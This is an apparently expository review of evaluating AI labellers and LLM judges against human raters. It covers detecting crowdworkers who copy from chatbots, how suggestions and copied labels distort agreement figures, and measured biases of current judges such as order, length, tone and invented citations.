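Checking whether a rater agrees with the others can miss a language model, because a model can agree with human raters about as well as a person does. In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) replaced the members of a group of human annotators one at a time with a language model and recalculated Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement. On film ratings, alpha stayed close enough to its original value for the researchers to call the model statistically indistinguishable from a person. They couldn't show this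 for PolitiFact, a dataset of fact-checked political claims, but that doesn't prove the model differed from a person there.

A detector can also use a rater's preferences. Li, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Your Judge?*, trained one on judgments whose source they knew. It received each judgment's score and features of the responses, such as length, vocabulary, sentence structure and hedging. If models favour long, complex answers more than people do, a rater who keeps choosing such answers looks more like a model.

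On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences between two responses, text detectors that the researchers adapted to find judgments made by models scored about 50–55% on F1. F1 combines the share of model judgments that a detector finds with the share of the judgments it flags that really are a model's, and guessing would score about 50% here. The new detector scored 63.9% when given a single judgment and 85.0% when given a group of 16 by the same judge.

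Those results depended on raters recording how strongly they preferred a response on a scale from −3 to 3. When the researchers reduced the scale to little more than which response won, F1 fell from 72.9% to 57.7%. Separate scores for several qualities give the detector much more information. On a dataset with such scores, it was almost perfect at recognising one model, but its F1 dropped to 66.9% when the judgments came from a mixture of models. Models that people rate highly were also harder to detect, so detection will probably get harder as models improve.

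Even 85% accuracy would be too low to justify dismissing raters. Suppose 100 of 1,000 raters use a model, and the detector correctly classifies 85% of them and 85% of the honest raters. It would flag 85 model users and 135 honest raters, so 61% of the flagged raters would be honest. These honest raters would tend to be people whose tastes resemble a model's, such as those who sincerely prefer longer answers. Collecting more labels per rater would reduce random errors, but it wouldn't protect honest raters who share a model's tastes.

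### Finding copied labels by comparing raters

*Peer prediction* scores people by how well their answers match or predict other people's, without needing the right answers. Its simpler forms reward copying, because two raters who copy the same chatbot will agree more than two who think for themselves. In *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025) try to measure only the agreement that copying from a language model can't account for.

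The company that buys the labels first has a language model label the same pairs, then groups the pairs by the model's answer. Within each group, it calculates how often a rater agrees with a colleague about the same pair, and subtracts how often the rater's answer on one pair matches the colleague's answer on a different pair. The difference is the rater's score for that group, and the rater's final score is a weighted average of the group scores.

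Take the pairs on which the model prefers response A. In an invented example, people lean towards A in 70% of these pairs and towards B in the other 30%, and a careful rater follows that leaning 80% of the time. The table compares three raters with a careful colleague:

| Rater | Agreement on the same pair | Agreement across different pairs | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 68% | 53% | 0.15 |
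| Copies the model | 62% | 62% | 0 |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 0 |

Someone who copies the model chooses A every time in this group, so their answers match the colleague's equally often whether or not the two are looking at the same pair. Careful raters agree more often when they look at the same pair, because they sometimes both notice something the model missed.

In this example, copiers would score higher on ordinary agreement than careful raters if enough people copied. If 30% of a rater's colleagues copied the model, a copier would agree with colleagues 73% of the time on average and a careful rater only 66%, so a company that kept the raters with the highest agreement would keep the copiers.

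The researchers tested their method on 10,461 comparisons of two responses, each judged by two ordinary raters and two experts. They replaced some raters with simulated cheats. Up to 20% copied GPT-4, up to 20% answered at random, and up to 20% usually gave the most common answer. The method gave a genuine rater a higher score than a cheat about 85% of the time, compared with 65% to 70% for four older methods. In the worst tenth of trials, its success rate fell to 77% or below, while the older methods' rates fell to 45% or below, which is worse than guessing.

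Because the cheats were simulated, the experiment doesn't show how many real raters copy. Zhang and colleagues also treated every original label as honest, although they acknowledge that some of the original raters may have cheated. In the main test, the company and the cheats used the same model. When they used different models, the company's labels often left much of the similarity between copied and human labels unexplained. A company would therefore have to guess which chatbot its raters use, or try several.

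The method also needs at least two people to label the same pair, so it can't be used in projects that buy one label per pair. It works best against people who copy outright or guess. Someone who reads the responses, forms a view and then checks it with a chatbot is much harder to identify, and the researchers say detecting such mixtures of human and chatbot judgment may require many verified answers. An honest rater with unusual tastes could get a low score, because few colleagues would notice or value the same things.

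Recording how raters work may also help. De Langis and colleagues used a blurred interface that shows whether someone uncovered the text before choosing and makes the text harder to copy. But it can't show that the choice was the rater's own, and Velutharambath and colleagues warn that AI agents can now complete whole surveys without a person.

### When the interface suggests an answer

Some annotation systems show people a model's answer and ask them to check it. This breaks no rules, but the labels may still depend more on the model than on the person.

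In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) had 410 people on Prolific read excerpts from community discussions and mark which themes each one contained. In the main experiment, the discussions were about Covid vaccination in New York, and participants chose from 20 themes, such as family influence or mistrust. Some participants worked without help. Others saw GPT-4's suggestions as a list of tags, as the same list with a note that it came from AI, or as labels already highlighted on the screen. Five people judged each excerpt, and a theme counted if at least three of them chose it.

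Without help, the human majority chose 40% of the themes that GPT-4 had chosen. Suggestions raised this to between 81% and 87%, depending on how they were displayed. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI didn't prevent the increase. Highlighting the suggestions had a particularly strong effect on unanimity, with all five people choosing 38% of GPT-4's themes, compared with 8% without help.

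The suggestions also changed what an analyst would conclude about the discussions. Without help, the majority found only four of the 200 excerpts in which people had based their vaccine decisions on data. When they saw GPT-4's tags, they found 19.

Schroeder and colleagues then used the labels as a gold standard to score GPT-4. Its average F1 was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions as tags. GPT-4's answers were the same in both cases, so the entire gain came from the change in labels. When the researchers repeated the test with suggestions from Meta's Llama, Llama's average F1 rose from 0.44 to 0.79.

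Some of the assisted labels may have been better than unassisted ones. A person checking for 20 themes can easily overlook one, and a suggestion may remind them of it. The experiment had no independent set of correct answers to check the labels against, so it can't distinguish useful reminders from undue influence. Either way, the assisted labels are not an independent test of the model that suggested them.

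Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the effect. People with suggestions took longer per excerpt than people without them, though they also had to answer an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. They failed about as many attention checks, and most groups felt more confident in their answers. A developer who looked only at these three measures would have seen nothing wrong.

The task was choosing themes, and suggestions may affect preference labelling differently. Raters comparing two responses won't overlook one, as they might with 20 options, so they have one less reason to rely on suggestions. But when the responses are close in quality, many raters have only a weak preference, and a suggestion might determine which one they choose. Researchers could test this by showing a model's choice to a random half of the raters. Presenting the worse response as the model's choice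 on some pairs would also show whether raters follow bad suggestions as readily as good ones.

### How copied labels distort a comparison

Suppose that a researcher tests an AI labeller against labels that a company sold as human. People and the AI labeller really agree on 70% of pairs. However, 30% of the "human" labels came from raters who had asked the same model, which gives the same answer 95% of the time when someone asks it again. The measured agreement is then:

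0.7 × 0.70 + 0.3 × 0.95 = 0.775

The researcher would report 77.5% agreement, even though nobody's judgment has changed. If both sides choose each response equally often, chance-corrected agreement rises from 0.40 to 0.55, so correcting for chance doesn't remove the distortion.

The size of the error depends on which model the raters used. The third column assumes that they used a different model, which agrees with the AI labeller on 80% of pairs:

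| Share of labels copied | Measured agreement, same model | Measured agreement, different model |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 10% | 72.5% | 71.0% |
| 20% | 75.0% | 72.0% |
| 30% | 77.5% | 73.0% |
| 50% | 82.5% | 75.0% |

Both columns are calculated as if raters copy equally often on every kind of pair. If they copy mainly on difficult pairs, where people and models agree less than usual, the inflation could be larger. If the model they copy from agrees with the AI labeller less often than people do, copying would lower the measured figure instead.

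Copying can also make an AI labeller look better than a human rater. Suppose that two people also agree on 70% of pairs, and that each rater independently copies 30% of their labels. Both labels on a pair will be copies only 9% of the time, so measured agreement between raters rises much less:

0.91 × 0.70 + 0.09 × 0.95 = 0.723

The AI labeller's true rate of agreement with raters is the same as the raters' true rate of agreement with one another. But the researcher would find that the AI labeller agrees with raters 77.5% of the time and that raters agree with one another 72.3% of the time, and could easily conclude, wrongly, that the AI labeller represents human preferences better than another person does.

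The same labels would make it harder to compare training on human feedback with training on AI feedback, because 30% of the supposedly human labels would come from a model. The developer would also have paid human rates for those model-generated labels.

If the researcher knew the share of copied labels, they could reverse the calculation and recover the 70%. Since nobody knows that share, a safer approach is to collect a smaller set of labels from supervised annotators who have no access to a chatbot, and repeat the test on it. With 400 supervised pairs, the margin of error around 70% would be about 4.5 percentage points, small enough to detect an inflation of 7.5 points in most cases.

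## What does it mean when an AI labeller agrees with human raters?

Even when no labels are copied and every human rater works alone, it is unclear what an AI labeller's agreement with them proves. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) ranks agreement with human judgments as the most important test of an AI labeller, because AI labellers were originally meant to replace human annotators. Researchers usually compare how often the AI labeller agrees with people with how often people agree with one another. If the first figure is at least as high, they conclude that the AI labels are as good as human ones.

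### The evidence for human-level agreement

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with people on 85% of comparisons between chatbots' answers, while people agreed with one another on 81%. With ties included, the figures were 60% for GPT-4 and people and 63% among people, so which was higher depended on whether ties were counted.

By 2025, some researchers were using agreement with human raters as a pass mark for AI judges. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), three people labelled each of 1,994 items, with an average kappa of 0.80 between them. The study called this "human-level" and ranked 54 AI judges against it. GPT-4.5 scored 0.81, and the study also classed several judges with slightly lower scores as human-like. *GuessArena* (2025) collected "gold-standard" human labels for 1,200 items, found that GPT-4o matched 92% of them,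 and concluded that GPT-4o was a reliable judge.

Jin, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *TaP*, tested preference labels. Three PhD students and six language models compared the same 300 pairs of responses in Chinese:

| Labeller | Agreement with the other students | Agreement with the six models |
|---|---|---|
| Student 1 | 77–79% | 74–80% |
| Student 2 | 79–80% | 83–90% |
| Student 3 | 77–80% | 81–85% |

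The models agreed with one another on 90–96% of pairs. Jin and colleagues conclude that the models' labels reliably reflect human preferences, but how the models compare with human raters depends a good deal on the student. Student 1 agreed with the models about as often as with the other students, while Student 2 agreed with every model more often than with either of the other students.

The AI judge in *EUDAIMONIA* almost matched human agreement in the first test, but AI models did less well in the second. People and models judged whether 180 new responses broke particular rules, with 20 responses for each of nine rules. People agreed with one another 86.7% of the time. The judge from the first test, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them 82.2% of the time, Gemini 3.1 Pro 79.4% and GPT-5.4 71.7%. On whether a response was too flattering, people agreed with one another 90% of the time, while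 no model agreed with them more than 70% of the time.

The same AI labels can also look good or poor depending on who supplies the human labels. *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) compared a labeller based on GPT-4 with employees who had gone through several rounds of training and with outside raters from the general public. On 85 examples, the AI labeller matched the trained employees 64% of the time and the outside raters 44% of the time.

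The researchers deliberately picked examples on which the two groups had mostly disagreed, so these figures are not general agreement rates. Yan and colleagues nevertheless compare the 64% with the 70% agreement between the two human groups on a broader set of 209 examples, and present it as a drop. It is fairer to compare the 64% with the 44%, because both come from the same examples. When trained and untrained people disagreed, the AI labeller sided more often with the trained people.

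### What agreement shows when there is a right answer

Suppose that one response in each pair really is better. Each person picks it with probability p, and the AI labeller picks it with probability q. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that a pair that fools one labeller is no more likely than any other to fool the next. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong:

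human–human agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

human–AI agreement = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If people are right 80% of the time, they agree with one another on 68% of pairs. An AI labeller that is right 90% of the time agrees with them on 74%. One that never makes a mistake agrees with them on only 80%, because people are wrong about the rest.

Subtracting the first formula from the second gives (2p − 1)(q − p). So if people are right more than half the time, an AI labeller can agree with them more than they agree with one another only if it is more accurate than they are. Under these assumptions the usual argument is sound, and the AI labeller's advantage in accuracy is even larger than its advantage in agreement. In the example, ten extra points of accuracy add only six points of agreement.

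Agreement can't show that people are right more than half the time. Raters who are right on 20% of pairs agree on 68% of them, the same rate as raters who are right on 80%. Someone has to check at least some of the answers to rule out the lower figure.

The assumption of independent errors is easier to test. If every pair in *TaP* had a right answer, the students' average agreement of 78% would imply that they were right 88% of the time. Their average agreement with the models, 83%, would then imply that the models were right 94% of the time. Two models with that accuracy and independent errors should agree on 88% of pairs, but the models' average agreement with each other was 93%. This calculation is rough because it ignores ties, and many of the pairs may have no right answer. Still, it suggests that the models shared mistakes or preferences.

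### When people and the AI labeller make the same mistakes

Agreement becomes misleading when people and the AI labeller tend to be wrong about the same pairs. Suppose that in 20% of pairs, one response contains a confident falsehood, and people pick the better response only 30% of the time. On the remaining pairs they are right 90% of the time. Their overall accuracy is:

0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.78

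Within each kind of pair, errors are still independent. People therefore agree with one another on 58% of the pairs with a falsehood and 82% of the others, or 77.2% overall. The table shows how four AI labellers would do:

| AI labeller | Accuracy | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Has the same weakness as people | 78% | 77.2% |
| Is right 90% of the time on both kinds of pair | 90% | 72.4% |
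| Is always right | 100% | 78.0% |
| Falls for every confident falsehood but is otherwise always right | 80% | 86.0% |

The second labeller is 12 points more accurate than the first but agrees with people less often. Its agreement rate is also below the 77.2% between people, so a researcher using the ordinary test would call it worse than human. The labeller that accepts every falsehood has the highest agreement with people, well above the one that is always right.

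A larger sample would only make the researcher more confident in the wrong choice, because these differences aren't due to chance. Correcting for chance agreement doesn't change the order. If the researcher keeps rewriting the AI labeller's instructions to maximize its agreement with people, the labeller may learn to make the same mistakes they do.

The example shows that the worse labeller can score higher when tested against human labels, even when every rater is honest and the sample is large. The percentages are invented, and the example doesn't establish whether real AI labellers share people's weaknesses.

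### Majority votes and expert review

Using the majority vote of several raters makes the problem worse. Against the majority vote of three raters, the labeller with the human weakness would score 82.5% and the more accurate one 75.7%, so the gap grows from 4.8 points to 6.8. With a very large number of raters, the majority would be wrong about every confident falsehood, and the scores would be 86% and 74%.

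Even when many people label an item, its gold label can be arbitrary. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) used three sets of 1,000 items, each labelled by 100 people. On 28 items the leading labels were exactly tied, and the dataset's software had kept whichever it counted first. A panel of AI judges is not a safe substitute. The study tested nine, and all of them were wrong on 51 items. Because their errors were correlated, the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

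Expert review helps if the experts have something the raters lacked, such as time to look up the facts. To save money, a researcher might send experts only the pairs on which the human rater and the AI labeller disagree. But the experts would never see the pairs that both got wrong, so the labeller's answers on those pairs would still count as correct. In the example, even if the experts made no mistakes, the labeller that shares the human weakness would appear 88.6% accurate instead of 78%. The better labeller would appear 92.2% accurate instead of 90%.

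A researcher who wants to choose between two AI labellers can instead ask the experts about every pair on which those two differ. The two in the example would differ on about 28% of pairs. The experts would side with the better labeller on 19.8% of all pairs and with the other on 7.8%, which gives the true difference in accuracy of 12 points. This identifies the better labeller but doesn't measure how accurate either one is, because the experts still don't see the pairs on which both are wrong.

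### Estimating the truth from the labels

Statisticians have long tried to infer right answers from unreliable labels alone. The standard method, which Dawid and Skene published in 1979, treats the right answer to each item as unknown and gives each labeller a table of error rates. It uses the current error rates to calculate how likely each answer is to be right, then uses those probabilities to update the error rates, and repeats until the estimates settle.

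The method can overrule a majority. If a labeller who is right 90% of the time picks A and two who are right 60% of the time pick B, the odds in favour of A are:

(0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6)² = 4

Answer A has an 80% chance of being right, assuming both answers were equally likely to begin with. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) notes that later versions also estimate each item's difficulty.

The basic method assumes that labellers' errors are independent once the right answer is fixed. Suppose a researcher applies it to a very large sample of the pairs with confident falsehoods, using labels from two people who are each right 78% of the time and the AI labeller that is right 90% of the time. The method would estimate 87% for the people and 80% for the AI labeller. It treats what most labellers have in common as the truth, so it counts their shared mistakes as correct answers. The researcher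 couldn't detect the error from the results, because with three labellers the wrong estimates reproduce every pattern in the labels exactly.

Verified answers can anchor the estimates. *Empirical Study on the Characteristics and Evolution of AI-usage in GitHub Repositories* (2026) used Dawid and Skene's method to combine the labels of two language models, and set the starting values from 400 human labels. This helps only to the extent that the human labels are correct. Some newer statistical models allow for correlated errors, but they need an anchor too. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) found strong correlations between repeated judgments in every setting it tested, and built a model to account for them. It treated the published human labels as the truth, although it found some of them hard to defend among the items on which the AI judges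 disagreed most.

Other researchers use human labels to correct an AI judge's results without replacing the judge. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, estimate from a small human-labelled sample how often the judge flags faulty responses and how often it wrongly flags sound ones. If those rates are 90% and 10%, for instance, and a quarter of a model's responses are faulty, the judge will flag 30% of them:

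0.25 × 0.90 + 0.75 × 0.10 = 0.30

Knowing this, a researcher who sees 30% can correct it to 25%. The calculation treats the human labels as correct, so if people and the judge overlook the same faults, it counts responses with those faults as sound. The judge then seems to catch a larger share of faults than it does, and the corrected failure rate comes out too low.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that calibrating a judge on imperfect human labels measures its agreement with the annotator, not its correctness. The paper gives a formula that removes the effect of human error, but using it requires knowing how often the annotators are wrong, and their errors must be independent of the judge's.

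### The alternative annotator test

Some researchers ask a more modest question: would this AI labeller be as useful as one more rater from the same group? Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a formal test. At least three people label the same 50 to 100 items, and the researcher then follows these steps:

1. Set one rater aside and, for each item, count how many of the remaining raters that person matches and how many the AI labeller matches.
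2. Calculate how often the AI labeller does at least as well as the rater, and how often the rater does at least as well as the AI labeller.
3. Test whether the AI labeller's figure is higher after subtracting an allowance from the rater's, since human labels cost more. The allowance is 10 percentage points for crowdworkers, 15 for skilled annotators and 20 for experts.
4. Repeat this for every rater, with a correction for running several tests. The AI labeller passes if it beats at least half of them.

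Calderon and colleagues tested six models on ten datasets. With plain instructions, at least one model passed on eight. None passed on the comparisons from MT-Bench, the dataset on which GPT-4 had seemed to match human agreement in 2023. This doesn't show that the models were worse than the experts who labelled them, because the sample had only 120 comparisons, with about two labels each, and a model is unlikely to pass when the raters often disagree.

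The test is designed to reward agreement with the raters. Calderon and colleagues prove that, for choices between categories, a labeller scores best by always giving the raters' majority answer. In the example with confident falsehoods, the labeller that is right 90% of the time trails a typical rater by 4.8 points. That gap is within the allowance for crowdworkers, so the labeller would pass with enough items. But the score that Calderon and colleagues recommend for ranking AI labellers would place it below the labeller that shares the human weakness.

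The original test needs several labels from each rater, which many preference datasets lack. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the AI labeller's, and recalculates Krippendorff's alpha. The AI labeller passes if the test can rule out that the swap increases disagreement by more than 10%. In trials with 18 models and 20 datasets, models passed in 71 of 201 combinations, or 95 when the researchers used the best instructions for each.

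Passing the test means little when the human raters hardly agree with each other. In simulations, even a labeller that answered at random sometimes passed when the human raters' alpha was below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated images, videos or voices fell below 0.2.

They also checked whether passing the test goes with accuracy, using photographs of objects with known labels. People were right 94% of the time. Eight of the nine combinations of model and instructions that were at least that accurate passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. This is good evidence for the test on that task, but weaker evidence for how it handles fluent falsehoods, because people made few mistakes that a model could share.

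Omar and colleagues call shared bias a limitation of every test that relies on human labels. But a shared bias doesn't always let a bad labeller through. When they simulated one, labellers noisier than the human raters still passed less than 5% of the time. It also wouldn't be wrong to pass a labeller that has the same weakness as the human raters, since it is exactly as accurate as they are, but it would be a mistake to prefer it to a more accurate labeller.

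### Items with known answers

The most direct solution is to test AI labellers on items whose answers someone has verified, as *JudgeBench* does. In the example, 200 verified pairs would usually be enough to tell a labeller that is right 78% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time, provided that a fifth of the pairs contained a confident falsehood. A test of mathematics and programming problems might contain very few such pairs, and a labeller's accuracy on it might not carry over to medical advice.

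Researchers can also test the human labels when the right answers are known. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) asked two people and several AI judges whether pairs of database entries referred to the same thing. The people's combined scores were right for every matching pair but only 82.7% of the non-matching ones, or 91.3% of pairs overall. The paper treats this as confirmation that the human labels were valid, and uses them as the gold standard for comparing the judges with people. Under that standard, a judge that made no mistakes would be penalised on about one non-matching pair in six.

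### Grading people with reward models

Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, reversed the usual test. They took eight reward models with high scores on RewardBench, a benchmark for such models, called them "gold", and used them to grade the human labels in Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless responses:

| Reward models that agreed with the human label | Share of labels |
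|---|---|
| None | 7.1% |
| One to three | 18.7% |
| Four to seven | 37.2% |
| All eight | 37.1% |

The researchers conclude that more than a quarter of the labels are doubtful. Some certainly look wrong. One user asked what to buy a dog for Christmas, and the rater preferred a response that suggested asking the dog over one that suggested a bed and toys.

Using reward models to check preference labels is circular as a general method. Developers train reward models on such labels, so if the labels are unreliable, the models may be too. Yeh and colleagues chose these eight models for their high scores on RewardBench, which are supposed to show closeness to human preferences. The models may also have learned the same habits from similar data, so a unanimous vote doesn't count as eight independent pieces of evidence. When the models and a rater disagree about a question with one right answer,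 at least one side is wrong, but we can't tell which from the vote.

Yeh and colleagues partly avoided this circularity by having three people judge 160 of the pairs again and explain their choices. The more reward models had agreed with an original label, the more often these people agreed with it too. The researchers also examined the pairs where the new majority and all eight models disagreed with the original label, and attributed 64% of these disagreements to plain mistakes by the original rater. This is better evidence than the models' outputs alone, but it comes from a small sample and still relies on human judgment.

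The new raters could also rate both responses as bad, and they often did so for the harmlessness data. The original rater had to choose between two poor responses in those cases, so a disagreement with the reward models doesn't show that the rater made a mistake.

The researchers then used their findings to clean the dataset and trained an assistant on the result. It won or tied in up to 77% of comparisons with an assistant trained on the original data, as judged by GPT-4. If GPT-4 and the reward models tend to favour the same responses, the assistant trained on cleaned data would win whether or not the labels had become more accurate.

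### When there is no right answer

When people choose between two poems about an optimistic goldfish, neither choice is wrong, so there is no accuracy to estimate and no shared error to worry about. If the aim is to learn what readers like, the AI labeller's agreement with them is direct evidence of how well it works. In one of Omar and colleagues' datasets, people judged how persuasive something was, and their agreement, measured by alpha, was 0.31. Replacing one of their labels with a model's lowered alpha to 0.18 or less for all 11 models, so the models were missing something on which people partly agreed.

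An AI labeller can agree with people more than they agree with one another by always siding with the majority, so a higher agreement rate doesn't make it better than a person. Suppose that 70% of readers prefer the first of two poems. Two readers chosen at random will agree 58% of the time, while an AI labeller that always picks the first poem will agree with 70% of readers. If it replaced all the raters, the labels would be unanimous and the data would no longer show that 30% of readers prefer the second poem.

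Omar and colleagues propose a stricter version of their test that also fails an AI labeller if it makes the labels too uniform. Another version tests the AI labeller against each group of raters separately. In their simulations of the ordinary test, an AI labeller that followed the tastes of a large group usually passed, while one that followed a small group seldom did when the large group dominated the raters. Passing the ordinary test therefore doesn't show that an AI labeller represents everyone whose labels were used in the test.

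An AI labeller may agree with human raters because it shares their biases. This can matter when the aim is to learn what people would choose after reading both responses properly. If raters pick the longer poem without finishing either, an AI labeller that favours longer responses will match them well. To find out whether it also predicts considered choices, researchers would need to compare its labels with the choices of people who had read both poems to the end.

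## Do AI labellers make the same mistakes?

AI labellers share some human weaknesses, but the strongest models of 2026 repeat their verdicts more reliably than people do and, unlike earlier models, don't reward padding. They still have faults of their own, and different models tend to get the same items wrong, so a panel of them corrects fewer mistakes than its size suggests.

Much of the newest evidence comes from *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026), which tested seven LLM judges, two from 2024 and five current ones, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. Each judge compared two responses, one of which the dataset marked as better. The researchers then changed one thing, such as the order of the responses, and checked whether the verdict changed. They also sent every original prompt twice to see how often verdicts changed when nothing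 else did. Swapping the responses changed 26% of GPT-4o's verdicts, but repeating the prompt changed about 5%, so the swap accounts for about 21 percentage points.

### Length

AI labellers differ in whether they prefer padded answers. *Judging the Judges* tested five AI judges on padded and cut-off answers. Three preferred the padded versions, scoring +0.24 to +0.44 on a scale where zero is neutral. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude leaned towards the shorter version at −0.12. All five chose the complete answer over the cut-off one at least 88% of the time.

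Lukassen and colleagues found that padding the worse answer lowered the accuracy of an older judge, GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 86% to 72% but hardly affected current judges. Padding the better answer, however, lowered the current judges' median accuracy from 97% to 85%. These judges had been told to ignore length, so they failed to follow their instructions. It is less clear that they judged badly, because a padded answer repeats itself and a reader might reasonably like it less.

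Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) conclude in *Reliability without Validity* that length bias is small under their instructions. They collected about 541,000 judgments from 21 judges, and the correlation between the verdict and the difference in length was below 0.011 for every judge. This is surprisingly low, because better answers often contain more, so even an unbiased judge should choose the longer one somewhat more often. With a few thousand comparisons, chance alone would also often produce a higher correlation. The result may therefore reflect how the study calculated the correlation, and the padding experiments are better evidence.

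### Tone, citations and flattery

Confident wording made crowdworkers report fewer errors, but none of these experiments isolates its effect on AI judges. Lukassen and colleagues tested emotional tone, using responses that GPT-4 Turbo had rewritten to sound cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. When the better response had one of these tones, the current judges' median accuracy fell from 97% to 30%, a far larger effect than padding had.

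People might also choose the calmer response. In one pair, the angry answer to a simple price question opens with a question about having to spell everything out. Both responses in each pair reached the right answer, so choosing the calmer one isn't a factual mistake, and the rewriting may have made the angry one less clear. The researchers say only human judgments of the same pairs could settle this.

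Invented citations had a similar effect. Adding one to the worse response raised the current judges' median accuracy from 67% to 89%, and adding one to the better response lowered it to 31%. GPT-3.5 Turbo instead favoured responses with citations. The current judges may be right to penalise these citations, since some were absurd, such as one crediting Nelson Mandela with a remark about birds leaving the nest. A test with real citations would show whether the judges also penalise good sourcing.

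There is less evidence on flattery. In *EUDAIMONIA*, AI models agreed with people about what was excessive flattery much less often than people agreed with one another. This suggests that AI labellers are worse at recognising flattery, but a labeller could miss flattery without preferring it.

A related weakness is deference to other people's opinions. Lukassen and colleagues added a claim that 60% to 90% of people preferred the worse response. This changed 15 in 100 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts beyond the changes expected by chance, but only one to six in 100 for the current judges. The models that changed their choices after Wu's objections were older, and they received the objections after choosing.

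### Factual errors

The best AI labellers are good at finding the correct answer when someone can verify it. Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges on both MT-Bench and JudgeBench. The table shows five of the judges, with ties excluded:

| Judge | Match with human preferences (MT-Bench) | Match with correct answers (JudgeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83.2% | 66.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84.1% | 66.4% |
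| GPT-5.4 | 83.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 84.8% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.9% | 96.4% |

The five judges match human preferences on MT-Bench almost equally well, yet their accuracy on JudgeBench differs by up to 30 points. A researcher who chose a judge by its agreement with people could easily have picked one that is wrong about a third of the time on harder questions. The gap doesn't prove that people were wrong on MT-Bench, because the two benchmarks contain different tasks.

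Current judges also notice bad reasoning when it is obvious. Lukassen and colleagues took answers and replaced the reasoning with nonsense, such as dividing a price by a number of unicorn horns, but kept the right result. Current judges switched to the other response in 89% to 97% of cases, compared with 62% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The crowdworkers in Park and colleagues' experiment caught far fewer planted errors, but those errors were much subtler. Neither experiment shows how well AI labellers find a single false claim in an otherwise good answer about history or medicine.

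### Repetition, rewording and order

AI labellers are more likely than people to give the same verdict twice. On everyday requests, Lukassen and colleagues found that current AI judges did so on 91% to 98% of pairs. People managed 68% in the small repeat test from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, though that test used different material and had a three-day gap. An AI labeller's consistency depends on temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. Norman and colleagues cite studies in which judges repeated more than 95% of their verdicts at a temperature of zero, but as few as 70% at a temperature of one.

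There is less evidence on rewording. Lukassen and colleagues put the same request into three formats, but only for *typed decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. Most of these are language models trained further for this purpose. Changing the format altered about 5% of their verdicts. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* reworded its instructions to ordinary LLM judges, and the panel's accuracy changed by less than one percentage point, though many individual verdicts could still have changed in opposite directions.

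AI labellers are known to be sensitive to the order of the responses, but this fault has shrunk. Beyond the changes caused by repetition alone, swapping the responses changed 37% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts and 21% of GPT-4o's, but only 1% to 6% for the five current judges that Lukassen and colleagues tested. Order still biased all eight typed decision models, with effects of 8% to 24%, even though they were released in 2026.

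The improvement also varies among ordinary judges. In early 2026, Norman and colleagues showed 16 judges pairs of answers in both orders. The typical judge changed its verdict when the order was swapped on 9% of MT-Bench pairs and 17% of the harder JudgeBench pairs. For Llama 3.3 70B, the rate rose from 8% to 25%, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were less sensitive to order on the harder pairs.

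An AI judge can be almost perfectly consistent and still favour responses because of their position. Qwen 3 8B had a test–retest reliability of 0.992, where 1 means identical verdicts every time, yet it favoured one position 69% of the time. Lee and colleagues averaged the results from both orders, which removes the position preference but requires judging each pair twice. Averaging also can't identify the better response when the judge simply picks whichever comes first.

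### Favouring their own family

AI labellers may also favour text from their own model or its relatives. Lukassen and colleagues cite earlier work that found this, but did not test it themselves because typed decision models don't write responses. They tested the effect of model names by replacing the neutral labels on the responses, giving the worse response a strong current name such as Claude Opus 5.5 and the better one an older name such as Llama-2-7B. Four of the five current judges changed at most two verdicts in 100 beyond chance, and Claude Haiku 5.5 changed six. Names therefore have little influence on most of these judges, but a judge could still favour its family's style when the responses carry no model names.

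An AI judge may prefer answers from its own model family because they are better, so researchers can test for bias by asking judges from two families about the same pairs. Suppose a GPT judge prefers GPT's answer to Claude's 60% of the time, and a Claude judge does so 45% of the time. Answer quality can't explain the 15-point gap, because both judges saw the same answers. This bias matters most on leaderboards that compare different companies' models. When a developer collects labels on two responses from the same assistant, neither gains an advantage because both come from the same family.

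### Do AI labellers inherit human faults?

AI labels are not independent of human labels, because developers train AI labellers on human text and usually on human preference labels too. If human raters reward a certain style, a model may learn both to produce that style and to rate it higher when used as a judge.

AI labellers don't always inherit human mistakes. People often choose longer answers, but current judges penalise padding, so something in their training has removed or reversed any such preference. Later training may also add faults. Qwen3.8-27B changed six verdicts in 100 beyond chance when told that a majority preferred the worse response. Two typed decision models that other companies built from it changed 26 and 27. The further training may have caused the increase, but these models also receive the question in a different form and write no explanation, and Lukassen and colleagues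 can't separate these causes.

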